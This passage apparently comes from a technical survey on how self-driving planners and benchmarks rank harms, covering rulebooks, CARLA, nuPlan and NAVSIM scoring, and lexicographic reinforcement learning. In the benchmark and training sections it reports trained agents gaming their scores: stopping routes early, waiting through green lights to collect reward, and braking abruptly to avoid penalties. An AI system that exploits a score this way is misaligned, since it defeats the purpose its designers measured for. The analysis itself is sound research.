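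nuTonomy tested this order with two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions had the same rank, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and a slower impact. When fault ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. From the published figures, that impact would have been at roughly 15 km/h, so ranking fault first probably did little harm in this case.

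It could do much more. Suppose a minibus carrying six people pulls out illegally in front of the car. Staying in lane injures all six, while swerving scrapes the side of an oncoming vehicle. The scrape would be the car's fault and the injuries would not, so the car stays in lane and hits the minibus. This ranks avoiding minor damage to a vehicle above avoiding injury to six people, contrary to Rule 7 of the German Ethics Commission, which has no exception for blameless collisions.

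A designer could restore the ranking of people above property with four rules, in the order at-fault injury, other injury, at-fault damage, other damage. The car would then scrape the oncoming vehicle. But it would still injure six people without being at fault to avoid injuring one through its own fault. Ranking total injury first and fault second avoids this, but then fault matters only when the injuries are equal. A compromise is to give all injuries the same rank and count at-fault injuries double. One at-fault injury then counts as much as two others, so the car would no longer injure six people to avoid it. This brings back an exchange rate, but only between at-fault and other injuries.

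A good argument for giving fault some weight is that the oncoming driver did nothing to create the danger and relies on other vehicles to stay on their own side. But the manufacturer may have to pay for collisions that its car causes, so it has a financial interest in ranking fault first. The car would also have to judge fault in a fraction of a second from incomplete information, while courts can take months to decide the same question.

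### Changing a rulebook without reversing its choices

Censi and colleagues define three operations for adding detail to a rulebook:

- *Priority refinement* ranks two rules that were previously unranked.
- *Rule aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their violations with positive weights.
- *Rule augmentation* adds a new rule below all the others.

They prove that all three operations preserve every strict preference, so an outcome that was better than another under the old rulebook is still better under the new one. The operations rank only pairs that were tied or incomparable. In the van example, ranking clearance above lane-keeping makes CROSS better than SQUEEZE and leaves WAIT last.

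Adding a higher-priority rule can reverse an existing preference. Suppose one trajectory keeps to the lane but frightens some cows, and another avoids frightening them but crosses the lane line. The first is better under a rulebook with no rule about animals. If the designer adds a rule about animals above lane-keeping, the second becomes better.

These operations would let a regulator publish a short rulebook for everyone and leave manufacturers to complete it without contradicting it. But the regulator would have to include every important rule from the start, because a rule against a danger discovered later would belong near the top, where adding it could overturn earlier choices.

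Aggregation also means that rulebooks don't remove weights entirely. In another nuTonomy test, the car had to change lanes before a left turn, but a stationary vehicle prevented it from doing so at the proper distance from the junction. The merged rule's violation score was the score for changing lanes late plus a constant times a measure of how far the car turned from its lane's direction. This constant was a weight, and it affected which path the planner chose.

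### Who sets the order

nuTonomy's engineers thought that they should not be the ones to choose the most important priorities. They wanted national and global regulation, after an informed public debate, to fix those that concern safety and liability. Apart from human safety at the top, they considered the order of all groups of rules open to discussion.

None of the official texts described earlier ranks rules in such detail, so manufacturers make these choices themselves. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. That manoeuvre ranked passenger comfort above keeping to the correct side of the road.

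Public opinion is another possible source. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos of a car driving through the same traffic in two different ways, and asked which was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios. Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data, and the researchers trained statistical models to predict the crowd's preference from violations of the same rules.

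The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided. On the others, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for the median participant. In the table, a small decision tree trained on the answers settles the undecided pairs. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the violations, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Model | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement where over 90% of participants chose the same video |
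|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% |

Some disagreement with the rulebook is inevitable because people differ about good driving. But even where participants were nearly unanimous, the rulebook's result differed from theirs about 13 per cent of the time.

Several of these failures came from the measures of violation, so reordering the rules would not have fixed them. None of 14 participants preferred the rulebook's choice of a lane change to keep away from a pedestrian who was not on the road. In another pair, 33 of 34 participants preferred the car that violated the clearance rule for pedestrians on the road more severely, because the other car was much faster.

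In one case, the order itself was wrong. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, but all 14 participants preferred a car that moved slightly onto the wrong side to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The choice resembles the one between CROSS and SQUEEZE. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of the higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data, which amounts to a tolerance.

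The trained models made a more serious mistake. In one pair, 29 of 34 participants preferred hitting another vehicle to hitting a pedestrian, but the logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome. About 14 per cent of pairs contained a collision, so collisions were not especially rare in the data. The rulebook cannot make this mistake when it compares known outcomes, because the rule against hitting pedestrians ranks highest. The random forest made it despite having the highest overall agreement in the table, so overall agreement is a poor guide to safety.

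The data cover sunny weather on two small maps without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Participants needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience, which excluded people who only walk or cycle. None of the 14 rules concerned progress, so the study does not show how long people think a car should wait behind a van.

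Helou and colleagues recommend that future participants explain each choice. Motional, the driverless-car company where most of these researchers worked, has released a dataset called nuReasoning, which includes human-verified reasons for a car's actions in 20,000 unusual scenarios. Such reasons could help distinguish objections to a rule's priority from objections to how its violation is measured.

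### Changing priorities to fit human judgements

*ScenicRules* is a benchmark with 19 rules in seven groups. It ranks the groups instead of every pair of rules, so if one group ranks above another, all of its rules outrank the other group's rules. The order tested against the crowd's judgements put direct threats to safety first, followed by keeping to the correct parts of the road, measures that make traffic safer and smoother, predictability to other road users, and precautions against future risks. This order agreed with the crowd 80.9 per cent of the time.

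Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate order to each scenario. Their program tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that raises agreement most, and repeats until no swap helps. The group for direct threats to safety always stays on top. Agreement rose to 86.0 per cent, the highest possible with any order of the remaining groups.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The four movable groups have 24 possible orders, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs of videos on average, so some orders will fit well by chance. Chang and colleagues do not report testing the new orders on judgements that the program had not used. The result is better evidence of the limits of reordering, because even the best order for every scenario leaves 14 per cent of the crowd's preferences unexplained. These must have other causes, such as the measures, the strictness of the order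 or noise in people's answers.

Agreement depends on how violations are measured. It fell by two percentage points when Chang and colleagues counted the car as being on the wrong side of the road only if its centre was there, rather than if any part of it was.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured a lane change to keep clear of them, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that the participants considered who had caused the lack of space. That supports giving fault some weight in minor clearance violations, but it is not evidence that people would accept more injuries to keep the car blameless.

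Some changes to the order of the rules are easy to justify. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road rules, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. But using a separate order for every scenario gives up one of a rulebook's main advantages, which is a stable list of priorities that outsiders can check in advance.

Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the test because of limitations in the data. They argue that including these aims would not have reduced agreement, because both rank lowest. But the van example casts doubt on ranking progress that low, and the test does not settle where progress should rank, which matters most in that example.

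Censi and colleagues propose learning details such as the minimum distance from an obstacle from local driving data. They say this cannot compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules still rank highest. That is true only if those rules cover every danger. If the collision rule ignores near misses, as EthicAR's risk estimate did, the car could learn to pass cyclists too closely without violating it.

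### Planning for the least violation

A planner needs a complete order to choose among incomparable trajectories, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) starts with one. Its planner takes over when the car's ordinary planner finds no trajectory that satisfies all the rules and a second program cannot repair a trajectory to satisfy them. Because the new trajectory breaks a rule, a safety operator or an automatic checker should approve it before the car follows it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

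The planner uses rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as always staying in the lane or eventually making progress. Each condition gives a number for how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates it. The standard measure records only the worst moment, so a car that crosses the line briefly can score the same as one that crosses it and never returns. Halder and colleagues therefore combine the size of a violation with its duration.

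They then divide each measure into levels. In their example, where a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, avoiding a collision ranks first, progress second and lane-keeping third.

| Trajectory | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
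| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. Progress has a maximum level of 6 and lane-keeping of 3, so together they add at most 27 points, less than the 32 added by one collision level. The trajectory with the lowest score is therefore always the best one in the strict order of levels. As with the similar reward described earlier, this holds only when the planner treats each trajectory's outcome as certain.

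The levels work like tolerances. One trajectory makes slightly more progress than the two above it, but all three have the same level, so lane-keeping determines the choice. Because every trajectory has a single score, the levels avoid the cycles described earlier, but a tiny difference can still change the choice at the boundary between two levels.

To find a low score, the planner generates hundreds of random sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates each one, and shifts its search towards the best. It repeats this with smaller random changes (20 times in one set of tests). Because it tries only a finite number of sequences, it may miss the best trajectory.

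The combined score requires solving a single problem instead of optimising one rule after another, as the conventional method does. Halder and colleagues expected this to take substantially less computing time. They also tested how much precision is lost by using levels, on 10,000 artificial problems with eight ranked conditions on a single variable. Finer levels brought the results closer to exact strict priority.

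A planner that compares trajectories explicitly has practical advantages over a learned policy. It applies the chosen order at every decision, and an engineer can identify the rule that decided between two candidates. A change in the law may require only a new order, while a learned policy would usually need more training, even if its reward came from a rulebook. But the planner can choose only among the trajectories it generates, and a correct order will not help if the planner wrongly predicts that the oncoming lane is clear.

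Chang and colleagues compared a hand-written driving program with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They used 227 simulated scenarios and a search program that looked for conditions in which the cars broke rules. The table shows the share of runs with at least one violation of any rule, including the comfort rules.

| Scenarios | Hand-written program | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% |
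| Ordinary, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The learned policy broke rules more often than the hand-written program in ordinary traffic but slightly less often in near-accidents, where its violations were also less serious on average. The hand-written program only followed a given path, so the experiment did not test a planner that ranks candidate trajectories with a rulebook.

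## Multiplied penalties in driving benchmarks

A rulebook compares trajectories rule by rule, but a public benchmark has to rank whole driving systems and needs one number for each. The best-known benchmarks get it by multiplication. They measure progress, sometimes mixed with comfort and other merits, and multiply it by a factor p below one for each unwanted event:

score = progress × p₁ × p₂ × …

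Suppose a complete route earns 100 points and hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5. The collision removes 50 points if the car finishes the route, but only 5 if it breaks down after a tenth of the way. A fixed penalty would subtract the same amount from both drives. Each repeat of an infraction also removes fewer points than the last. On a complete route, hitting a first pedestrian removes 50 points, a second 25 and a third 12.5. If running a red light multiplies the score by 0.7, doing so once on an otherwise perfect drive removes 30 points, more than hitting the third pedestrian.

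A factor of zero is a *veto*, because nothing the car does well elsewhere can restore the score.

When the score starts from progress, a parked car scores zero, and a multiplied score can't fall below that. The indifference probability from the section on weighted sums is therefore never below 1. With a factor of 0.5, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car hits a pedestrian on every drive, and with a veto it still does unless a collision is certain.

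### The CARLA score and its coefficients

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which systems drive set routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty P and averaged over all routes. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* both define P as a plain product of factors. Version 2.1, in use since March 2025, replaces the product with a fraction, according to the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*:

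P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of events of each kind and c is the coefficient for that kind.

| Event | Factor, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient, version 2.1 | P after one event, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
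| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single event costs almost the same under both formulas, but several together do not.

| Events on one route | P, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | P, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two red lights | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Three red lights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Two static objects | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Four stop signs | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Under the old formula, running two red lights lowered the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian. Under the current formula, it takes three red lights to exceed the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Hitting two bollards still lowers the score more than hitting one pedestrian, and running four stop signs lowers it by exactly the same amount. The Leaderboard lists its coefficients in order of severity, with pedestrians at the top, but that order holds only for single events. The coefficient for a collision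 does not depend on the speed of impact.

The van example shows how lenient these penalties are when the outcome is uncertain. The published list has no coefficient for crossing a solid line. In scenarios that could block a car indefinitely, CARLA releases the car after four minutes and applies a coefficient of 0.4, the same as for a red light. If the van counted as such a scenario, a car that waited and made no other mistake would score about 71. A car that passed at once would score 100 if all went well and 50 if it hit a pedestrian. Passing would have the higher expected score unless the chance of hitting a pedestrian was above 57 per cent.

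### Stopping early to protect the score

A product of factors has another weakness on long routes, where a mediocre driver collects many infractions. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when such a driver should give up. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed, and I the average factor for each kilometre driven. The expected score is then roughly

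100 × x × I^(Lx)

Driving further completes more of the route but multiplies the score by more factors below one. If penalties multiply the score by an average factor of I per kilometre, the score peaks after −1 / ln I kilometres, however long the route is. The researchers estimated I at 0.43 for their own system, TF++, which learned to drive by imitating a rule-based planner. Penalties would therefore remove an average of 57 per cent of its score with each further kilometre, and on routes of about 10 km its score would peak at 1.18 km. Only a system with I above 0.907 would score highest by finishing a route of that length.

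They made TF++ stop after 1.5 km and compared the results on 20 long routes.

| TF++ | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 5.10 |
| Drives on, trained without data from the test town | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Stops early, trained without data from the test town | 10.9% | 3.73 |

The score rose more than fivefold although the car drove no better. Zimmerlin and colleagues also noted that no good entry on the official test routes completed more than 18.1 per cent of the distance, and concluded that all of them stopped early, whether by design or not. This is weaker evidence than their experiment, because a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route.

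They proposed multiplying the completed percentage by I itself, so that the penalty would depend on infractions per kilometre rather than their total. The CARLA Leaderboard adopted a different remedy. Its announcement of version 2.1 acknowledges that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop, blames the exponential form of the old penalty, and calls the new one linear. Strictly, only the bottom of the fraction is linear. For a car that runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route, the two formulas give these scores:

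| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 km | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 5 km | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 10 km | 2.8 | 20.0 |

If infractions occur at a steady rate of k coefficient points per kilometre, the new score is 100x / (1 + kLx), which always rises with x. A car can still gain by stopping just before a known danger. If it has completed 90 per cent of a route without an infraction, stopping gives it a higher expected score when the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the rest is above 20 per cent. Stopping is the right decision at that level of risk, but the threshold is far too high.

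The new formula also takes a smaller share of the remaining score for an infraction if the car has already committed others. The old formula always took half of the remaining score for hitting a pedestrian. In version 2.1, hitting a pedestrian still halves a clean score, but it takes only a sixth of the remaining score if the car has already run ten red lights.

### Vetoes in nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan is a simulator that starts from recorded city traffic and runs clips of 15 seconds. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, set out its closed-loop score as a product of two parts. One is a weighted average of time to collision, route completion, obedience to the speed limit and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. The other multiplies that average by terms for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress. Violating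 one of these hard conditions, for example by colliding, reduces the score to zero.

Without the progress veto, a parked car could earn 11/16 of the weighted average, or 69 per cent. With the veto, a car waiting behind a van gets zero if that counts as being stuck, the same score it would get for driving into the van.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark for systems that drive from camera images, and its score is a faster version of nuPlan's. A system sees one recorded scene and commits itself to a trajectory for the next four seconds. The benchmark simulates that trajectory while everyone else moves as in the recording, then computes

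score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC, the collision term, is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC, the term for staying on the drivable area, is 0 if the car leaves it. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort.

These vetoes penalize harm to people more than breaking a traffic cone, but no more than damaging another vehicle. Scraping the van's mirror gives the same zero as killing a cyclist. A car that swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a child gets the same zero as a car that hits the child, although the swerve would rank higher under strict priority.

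Vetoes also differ from strict priority when outcomes are uncertain, because a planner that averages the score over possible outcomes will trade some risk of collision for progress. A 1 per cent chance of a veto lowers the expected score by only 1 per cent. With full marks for safety and comfort, doubling progress from half of the reference to all of it raises the NAVSIM score from 0.79 to 1, which would justify up to about a 21 per cent chance of a collision. The TTC term is a partial safeguard, since a near miss lowers the score by 5/12, as much as the progress term can add.

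### Fault and forgiven infractions

NAVSIM does not penalize some collisions that it classifies as not the car's fault, such as those that happen while the car is stationary and certain collisions in which another vehicle hits it from behind. Rear collisions are exempt partly because NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so a following driver cannot brake when the simulated car does. NAVSIM gives blameless collisions no weight, whereas a rulebook would give them a lower rank. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the scene behind the car therefore matters little to the score. A planner could exploit this by braking too sharply for any following driver to stop in time.

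CARLA has the opposite problem. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it counts rear-end collisions as the tested car's fault, even when another vehicle runs a red light and hits it. The same drive can therefore get very different scores on the two benchmarks.

The first version of NAVSIM had no terms for traffic lights or for driving on the wrong side of the road. Version 2 multiplies the score by a term for each, as the formula in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) shows, and adds a lane-keeping term to the weighted average. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), if the human driver in the recording committed a violation, version 2 sets the term for that violation to 1 whatever the planner does, so the planner isn't penalized for it.

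If the reference planner finds a way past the van, the result would depend on the version. Under version 1, waiting scores 7/12, or 0.58, and crossing the solid line can score 1. Under version 2, waiting scores 11/16, or 0.69. Crossing scores 0 if the direction term falls to zero, but it can still score 1 if the recorded driver also passed the van in the oncoming lane. This resembles the written exceptions for infractions described earlier, but it is based on one person's driving, so if the recorded driver ran a red light, every planner that did the same would also go unpenalized.

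### The case for multiplied scores

A multiplied score suits these benchmarks because they compare systems built in different ways by unrelated teams. The score has fixed limits, so one disastrous route cannot dominate the average, and anyone can recompute it. Designers also do not have to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. In NAVSIM's first challenge, 143 teams submitted 463 entries, and the top three would have ranked the same if every term in the weighted average had been weighted equally.

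NAVSIM's designers also tested their score against full nuPlan simulations, using 37 rule-based planners and 114 learned ones. The score predicted performance in those simulations better than the usual measure, which is distance from the path a human drove. The designers publish the separate terms alongside the total, and say that future versions may need several objectives or another way of combining the terms.

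When a benchmark only ranks systems, a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian determines how far the collision moves a system down the table. Using it doesn't require anyone to believe that hitting a person is only as bad as running a few red lights. A high average score can still hide many imperfect routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, TF++ had a driving score of 84 but completed only 67 per cent of routes with a perfect score. Lenient penalties matter more when a car is trained to maximise the score.

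### Training on the CARLA score

Jaeger and colleagues did this with CaRL, an agent that learns by reinforcement learning from a reward closely modelled on the driving score:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one time step. The factors p reduce this reward while the car is speeding, driving uncomfortably or straying from its lane. Major infractions end the drive. These include any collision, running a red light or stop sign, leaving the road, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and red lights, and 0 for the rest.

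The main penalty for a collision is the loss of the remaining route. A car that crashes after 10 per cent of the route loses up to 91 points, while one that crashes after 99 per cent loses 2. Hitting a pedestrian, hitting a bollard and running a red light all carry the same penalty at the same place, so the reward discards the ranking in CARLA's coefficients. The researchers note that T could restore a ranking, but they keep it small so that a beginner does not lose points by starting to drive. Knox and colleagues objected to this kind of leniency, and the reward fails their first test because a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points while a car that never leaves its parking space earns none.

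The reward works fairly well for the van. The car earns nothing while it is in the oncoming lane, so it loses 3 points by driving 30 metres there on a 1 km route. Waiting carries no penalty, apart from discounting, until the 90 seconds run out and the car loses the rest of the route. The car should therefore wait if the van is about to leave and otherwise drive around it.

In tests on 36 CARLA routes, CaRL had a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach, an earlier agent trained on a sum of rewards. CaRL hit pedestrians at roughly a fortieth of Roach's rate and other vehicles at about a seventh. CaRL trained on 300 million time steps and Roach on 10 million, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. A rule-based planner with advance knowledge of each scenario scored 73.

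A smaller experiment does this better because it changed only the reward and the amount of experience the agent learns from at each update.

| Reward | Driving score, small batches | Driving score, large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's product | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the agent trained on the summed reward learned to stay put on many routes because it still earned points for its position and direction while stationary. This matters for training at scale because large batches let many computers gather experience at once. Roach's reward also gave the car points at every step for standing at a red light, so some agents waited through a green light to collect more at the next red one. CaRL caps the total reward for progress at 100 points, which removes the incentive to collect rewards indefinitely.

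### Tuning planners to nuPlan and NAVSIM

On nuPlan, the same reward caused a different problem. A car could finish its route before the 15 seconds were up, and after that it could not lose any reward. The agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues responded by awarding 60 of the 100 available points in equal parts for each step the car survived, and scaling the rest of the reward down to 40 points.

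With this repair, a car that crashes halfway through both the clip and its route earns 49.6 points, so it now ranks below a parked car that nobody hits, which earns 60. But the indifference probability is (100 − 60) / (100 − 49.6), or 79 per cent, so the reward still favours driving at crash risks that no one would accept.

With this reward, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic. The researchers then trained another version on nuPlan's own weighted terms, using twice as much training experience. The table gives the results in replayed traffic.

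| nuPlan term | CaRL | CaRL tuned to nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Time to collision | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Route completion | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Comfort | 89.1 | 97.1 |

The score rose by 2.6 points, but collisions did not fall, and most of the visible gain is in comfort. A reader who saw only the total might think the tuned planner was safer. Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend the planner's reward in general, because it led agents to stop driving in early trials on CARLA. nuPlan clips begin with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, which makes it harder for an agent to discover that standing still is advantageous.

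Entrants to the NAVSIM challenge soon began training their planners on the score used to evaluate them. The 2024 winner, Hydra-MDP, generated many candidate trajectories, predicted the terms of the score for each, and combined these predictions with a measure of how humanlike the trajectory was. It scored 91.3, against 83.9 for TransFuser, the imitation learner it extended. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the NAVSIM score both to build the training reward and to evaluate the planner. Any weakness in the score then affects training and testing in the same way, so the test cannot reveal it.

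By January 2026, the best planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) had scored 94.6, almost level with the recorded human drivers' 94.8, but the two lost points differently. The human drivers got full marks for collisions, partly because the benchmark's designers removed scenes in which the human scored below 80. They lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5. The planner scored 99.1 on collisions, so it must have made more progress than the humans to come this close overall.

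NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner that searches for the furthest safe advance, so a human driver who holds back loses points even if holding back was wise. The four-second simulation can't show whether the extra progress would have forced someone else to brake. *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the score measures a fixed trajectory through a recorded future rather than driving among people who react.

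## Whether trained agents keep the order

A trained agent may not follow the intended ranking of harms, even when its reward function encodes that ranking correctly. The agent estimates how much reward each action will bring over the rest of the drive and picks the action with the highest estimate, so errors in these estimates can reverse the intended order.

### How training loses a correct ranking

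A million simulated crossings will probably include no deaths, as the first section explained. An agent that tries each of the three actions at the van a million times will therefore usually estimate all three risks of death at zero, and under strict priority it then compares damage. If one death does occur, the agent estimates the risk of the action that led to it at 1 in a million, which is 50 to 100 times too high, and avoids that action. In about two out of nine such cases, the action it avoids is waiting, the safest of the three.

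Making crashes more frequent in the simulator gives the agent more to learn from, but it can distort the ranking. If the simulator has a hundred times as many oncoming cars as real roads do, crossing the line will look far more dangerous relative to squeezing past than it really is. The designer then has to give those crashes less weight in training to match their real frequency.

Estimates are noisy even for common events, because a neural network has to generalise to situations it has never met. An error of 0.001 in a probability would be small enough for most purposes, but it is 200,000 times the difference in the chance of a death between waiting and squeezing past. The errors also bias the agent's choice, because an agent that picks the best of several noisy estimates tends to pick an action whose danger it has underestimated.

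In a weighted sum, errors in estimating large penalties can hide small penalties. With a death at 10 million points, an estimate accurate to one ten-thousandth of that penalty can still be off by 1,000 points, equal to the penalty for ten infractions or 33 hours of delay. Dividing all the rewards by 10 million doesn't help, because the differences in delay shrink too.

Discounting reduces the weight of later harm, as in the first section's example of a crash thirty seconds away. A discount factor closer to 1 restores that weight, but the estimate then depends on a longer chain of predictions, each of which adds error.

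Finally, an agent has to explore, and this can leave it standing still, as the section on weighted sums explained. Random exploration also teaches some rules much later than others. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car acting at random may rarely reach a junction, so it may never learn who has right of way there.

### One value for each aim

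Li and Czarnecki gave each aim its own estimate of future reward, so that a collision and an uncomfortable lane change were no longer measured on the same scale. Their agent drove through a simulated junction of a major and a minor road, choosing from nine actions for speed and lane changes. Its four aims, in order of priority, were valid lane changes, safety, traffic rules, and comfort and speed. Hand-written code handled the first and last, and the agent learned safety and traffic rules.

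At each step the agent goes through its list of aims in order. For each aim, it keeps only the actions whose estimated future reward is within a tolerance t of the best, like the planner with tolerances described earlier. During training t was 0.2, and the penalty for a collision was 1. Suppose the safety estimates are −0.05 for braking, −0.15 for keeping speed and −0.60 for accelerating. The agent removes accelerating. If keeping speed would mean failing to yield, the agent removes that too when it considers the next aim, and it brakes.

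This method adapts the 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, which caps estimates at a fixed threshold for each aim, so that all actions that reach the threshold count as equal. Li and Czarnecki showed that the cap makes the algorithm sensitive to small errors. With a threshold of −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error above 0.002 in the network's estimate is enough to make a safe action look unsafe. With a factor of 0.999, the margin shrinks to 0.0002, so giving more weight to crashes further in the future requires a far more accurate network. Measuring the tolerance from the best available action avoids the cap.

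Ranking the aims also helps with exploration. To learn more about traffic rules, the agent chooses at random among the actions the safety filter allows, so it can practise yielding while avoiding actions it already rates as dangerous.

The table gives the share of 1,000 random test drives with each kind of violation. Drives that ran out of time count as failures to yield.

| Agent | Collision | Failure to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
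|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked aims | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked aims, separate estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The ranking can account only for the fall from 32.9 to 10.9 per cent. The further fall to 3.6 per cent came from a better network, which estimates the danger from up to 32 vehicles separately and uses the worst of these estimates. Li and Czarnecki tuned the safety tolerance by hand before the test, but they also tried several sets of weights for the weighted-sum agent, without much success. At one point in training, that agent's collisions fell, but only because it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had gone.

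The safety reward, at least in the simplified form the paper describes, can penalize a crash less than an escape from danger, and putting safety first cannot correct this flaw. The agent loses 1 point for a collision, which ends the drive, and 1 point for every step in which it is less than three seconds from a collision and getting closer. A car that spends five steps in danger and then escapes therefore loses 5 points, while one that crashes on the second step loses 2.

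Alcaraz adds a rank for loopholes, placed between violations and reward. At this rank, the agent minimises breaches of norms that it has caused to lapse, so a taxi that waits until evening to speed would score badly.

### What the convergence results guarantee

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent of this type eventually learns a policy that is best under strict priority. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and it needs five conditions:

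- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every reward stays within fixed bounds.
- Either the agent discounts every aim, or every policy eventually brings the task to an end.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its corrections shrink at a suitable rate.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, for every aim and state.

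No car can try every action in every situation infinitely often. The last condition is also hard to meet, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a designer generally cannot know the smallest difference in advance. At the van, the tolerance would have to be below 5 in a billion. If two actions tie exactly on any aim, as waiting and squeezing past do on infractions, no tolerance meets the condition as literally stated.

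For larger tolerances, the researchers prove a weaker result, that the shortfall on the highest-ranked aim is at most t / (1 − γ), where t is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 this is 100 times the tolerance, because the agent can fall short by the full tolerance at every step. A tolerance of 0.2, as in Li and Czarnecki's training, would allow a shortfall of 20 when the penalty for a collision is 1, so the bound guarantees no protection. To keep the shortfall below a 1 in 100 million chance of a death, the designer would need a tolerance of 1 in 10 billion.

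A second family of algorithms in the paper adjusts the policy directly. It improves the top-priority objective until progress stops, then improves the next one without letting the first get worse by more than a small amount. Lagrange multipliers enforce this condition, as they do for a risk limit. But here the agent finds the limit itself, so the designer does not need to know beforehand how safe a car can be on a given road. Neither family guarantees safety during training, which is a reason to train in a simulator.

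The experiments show two ways a ranking can fail. On a grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes sometimes moved the agent, one ranked agent was the safest of all but never earned any reward. In a driving task, agents had to cross a busy junction, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for arriving. All the trained agents, ranked or not, collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, though they learned to collect more reward.

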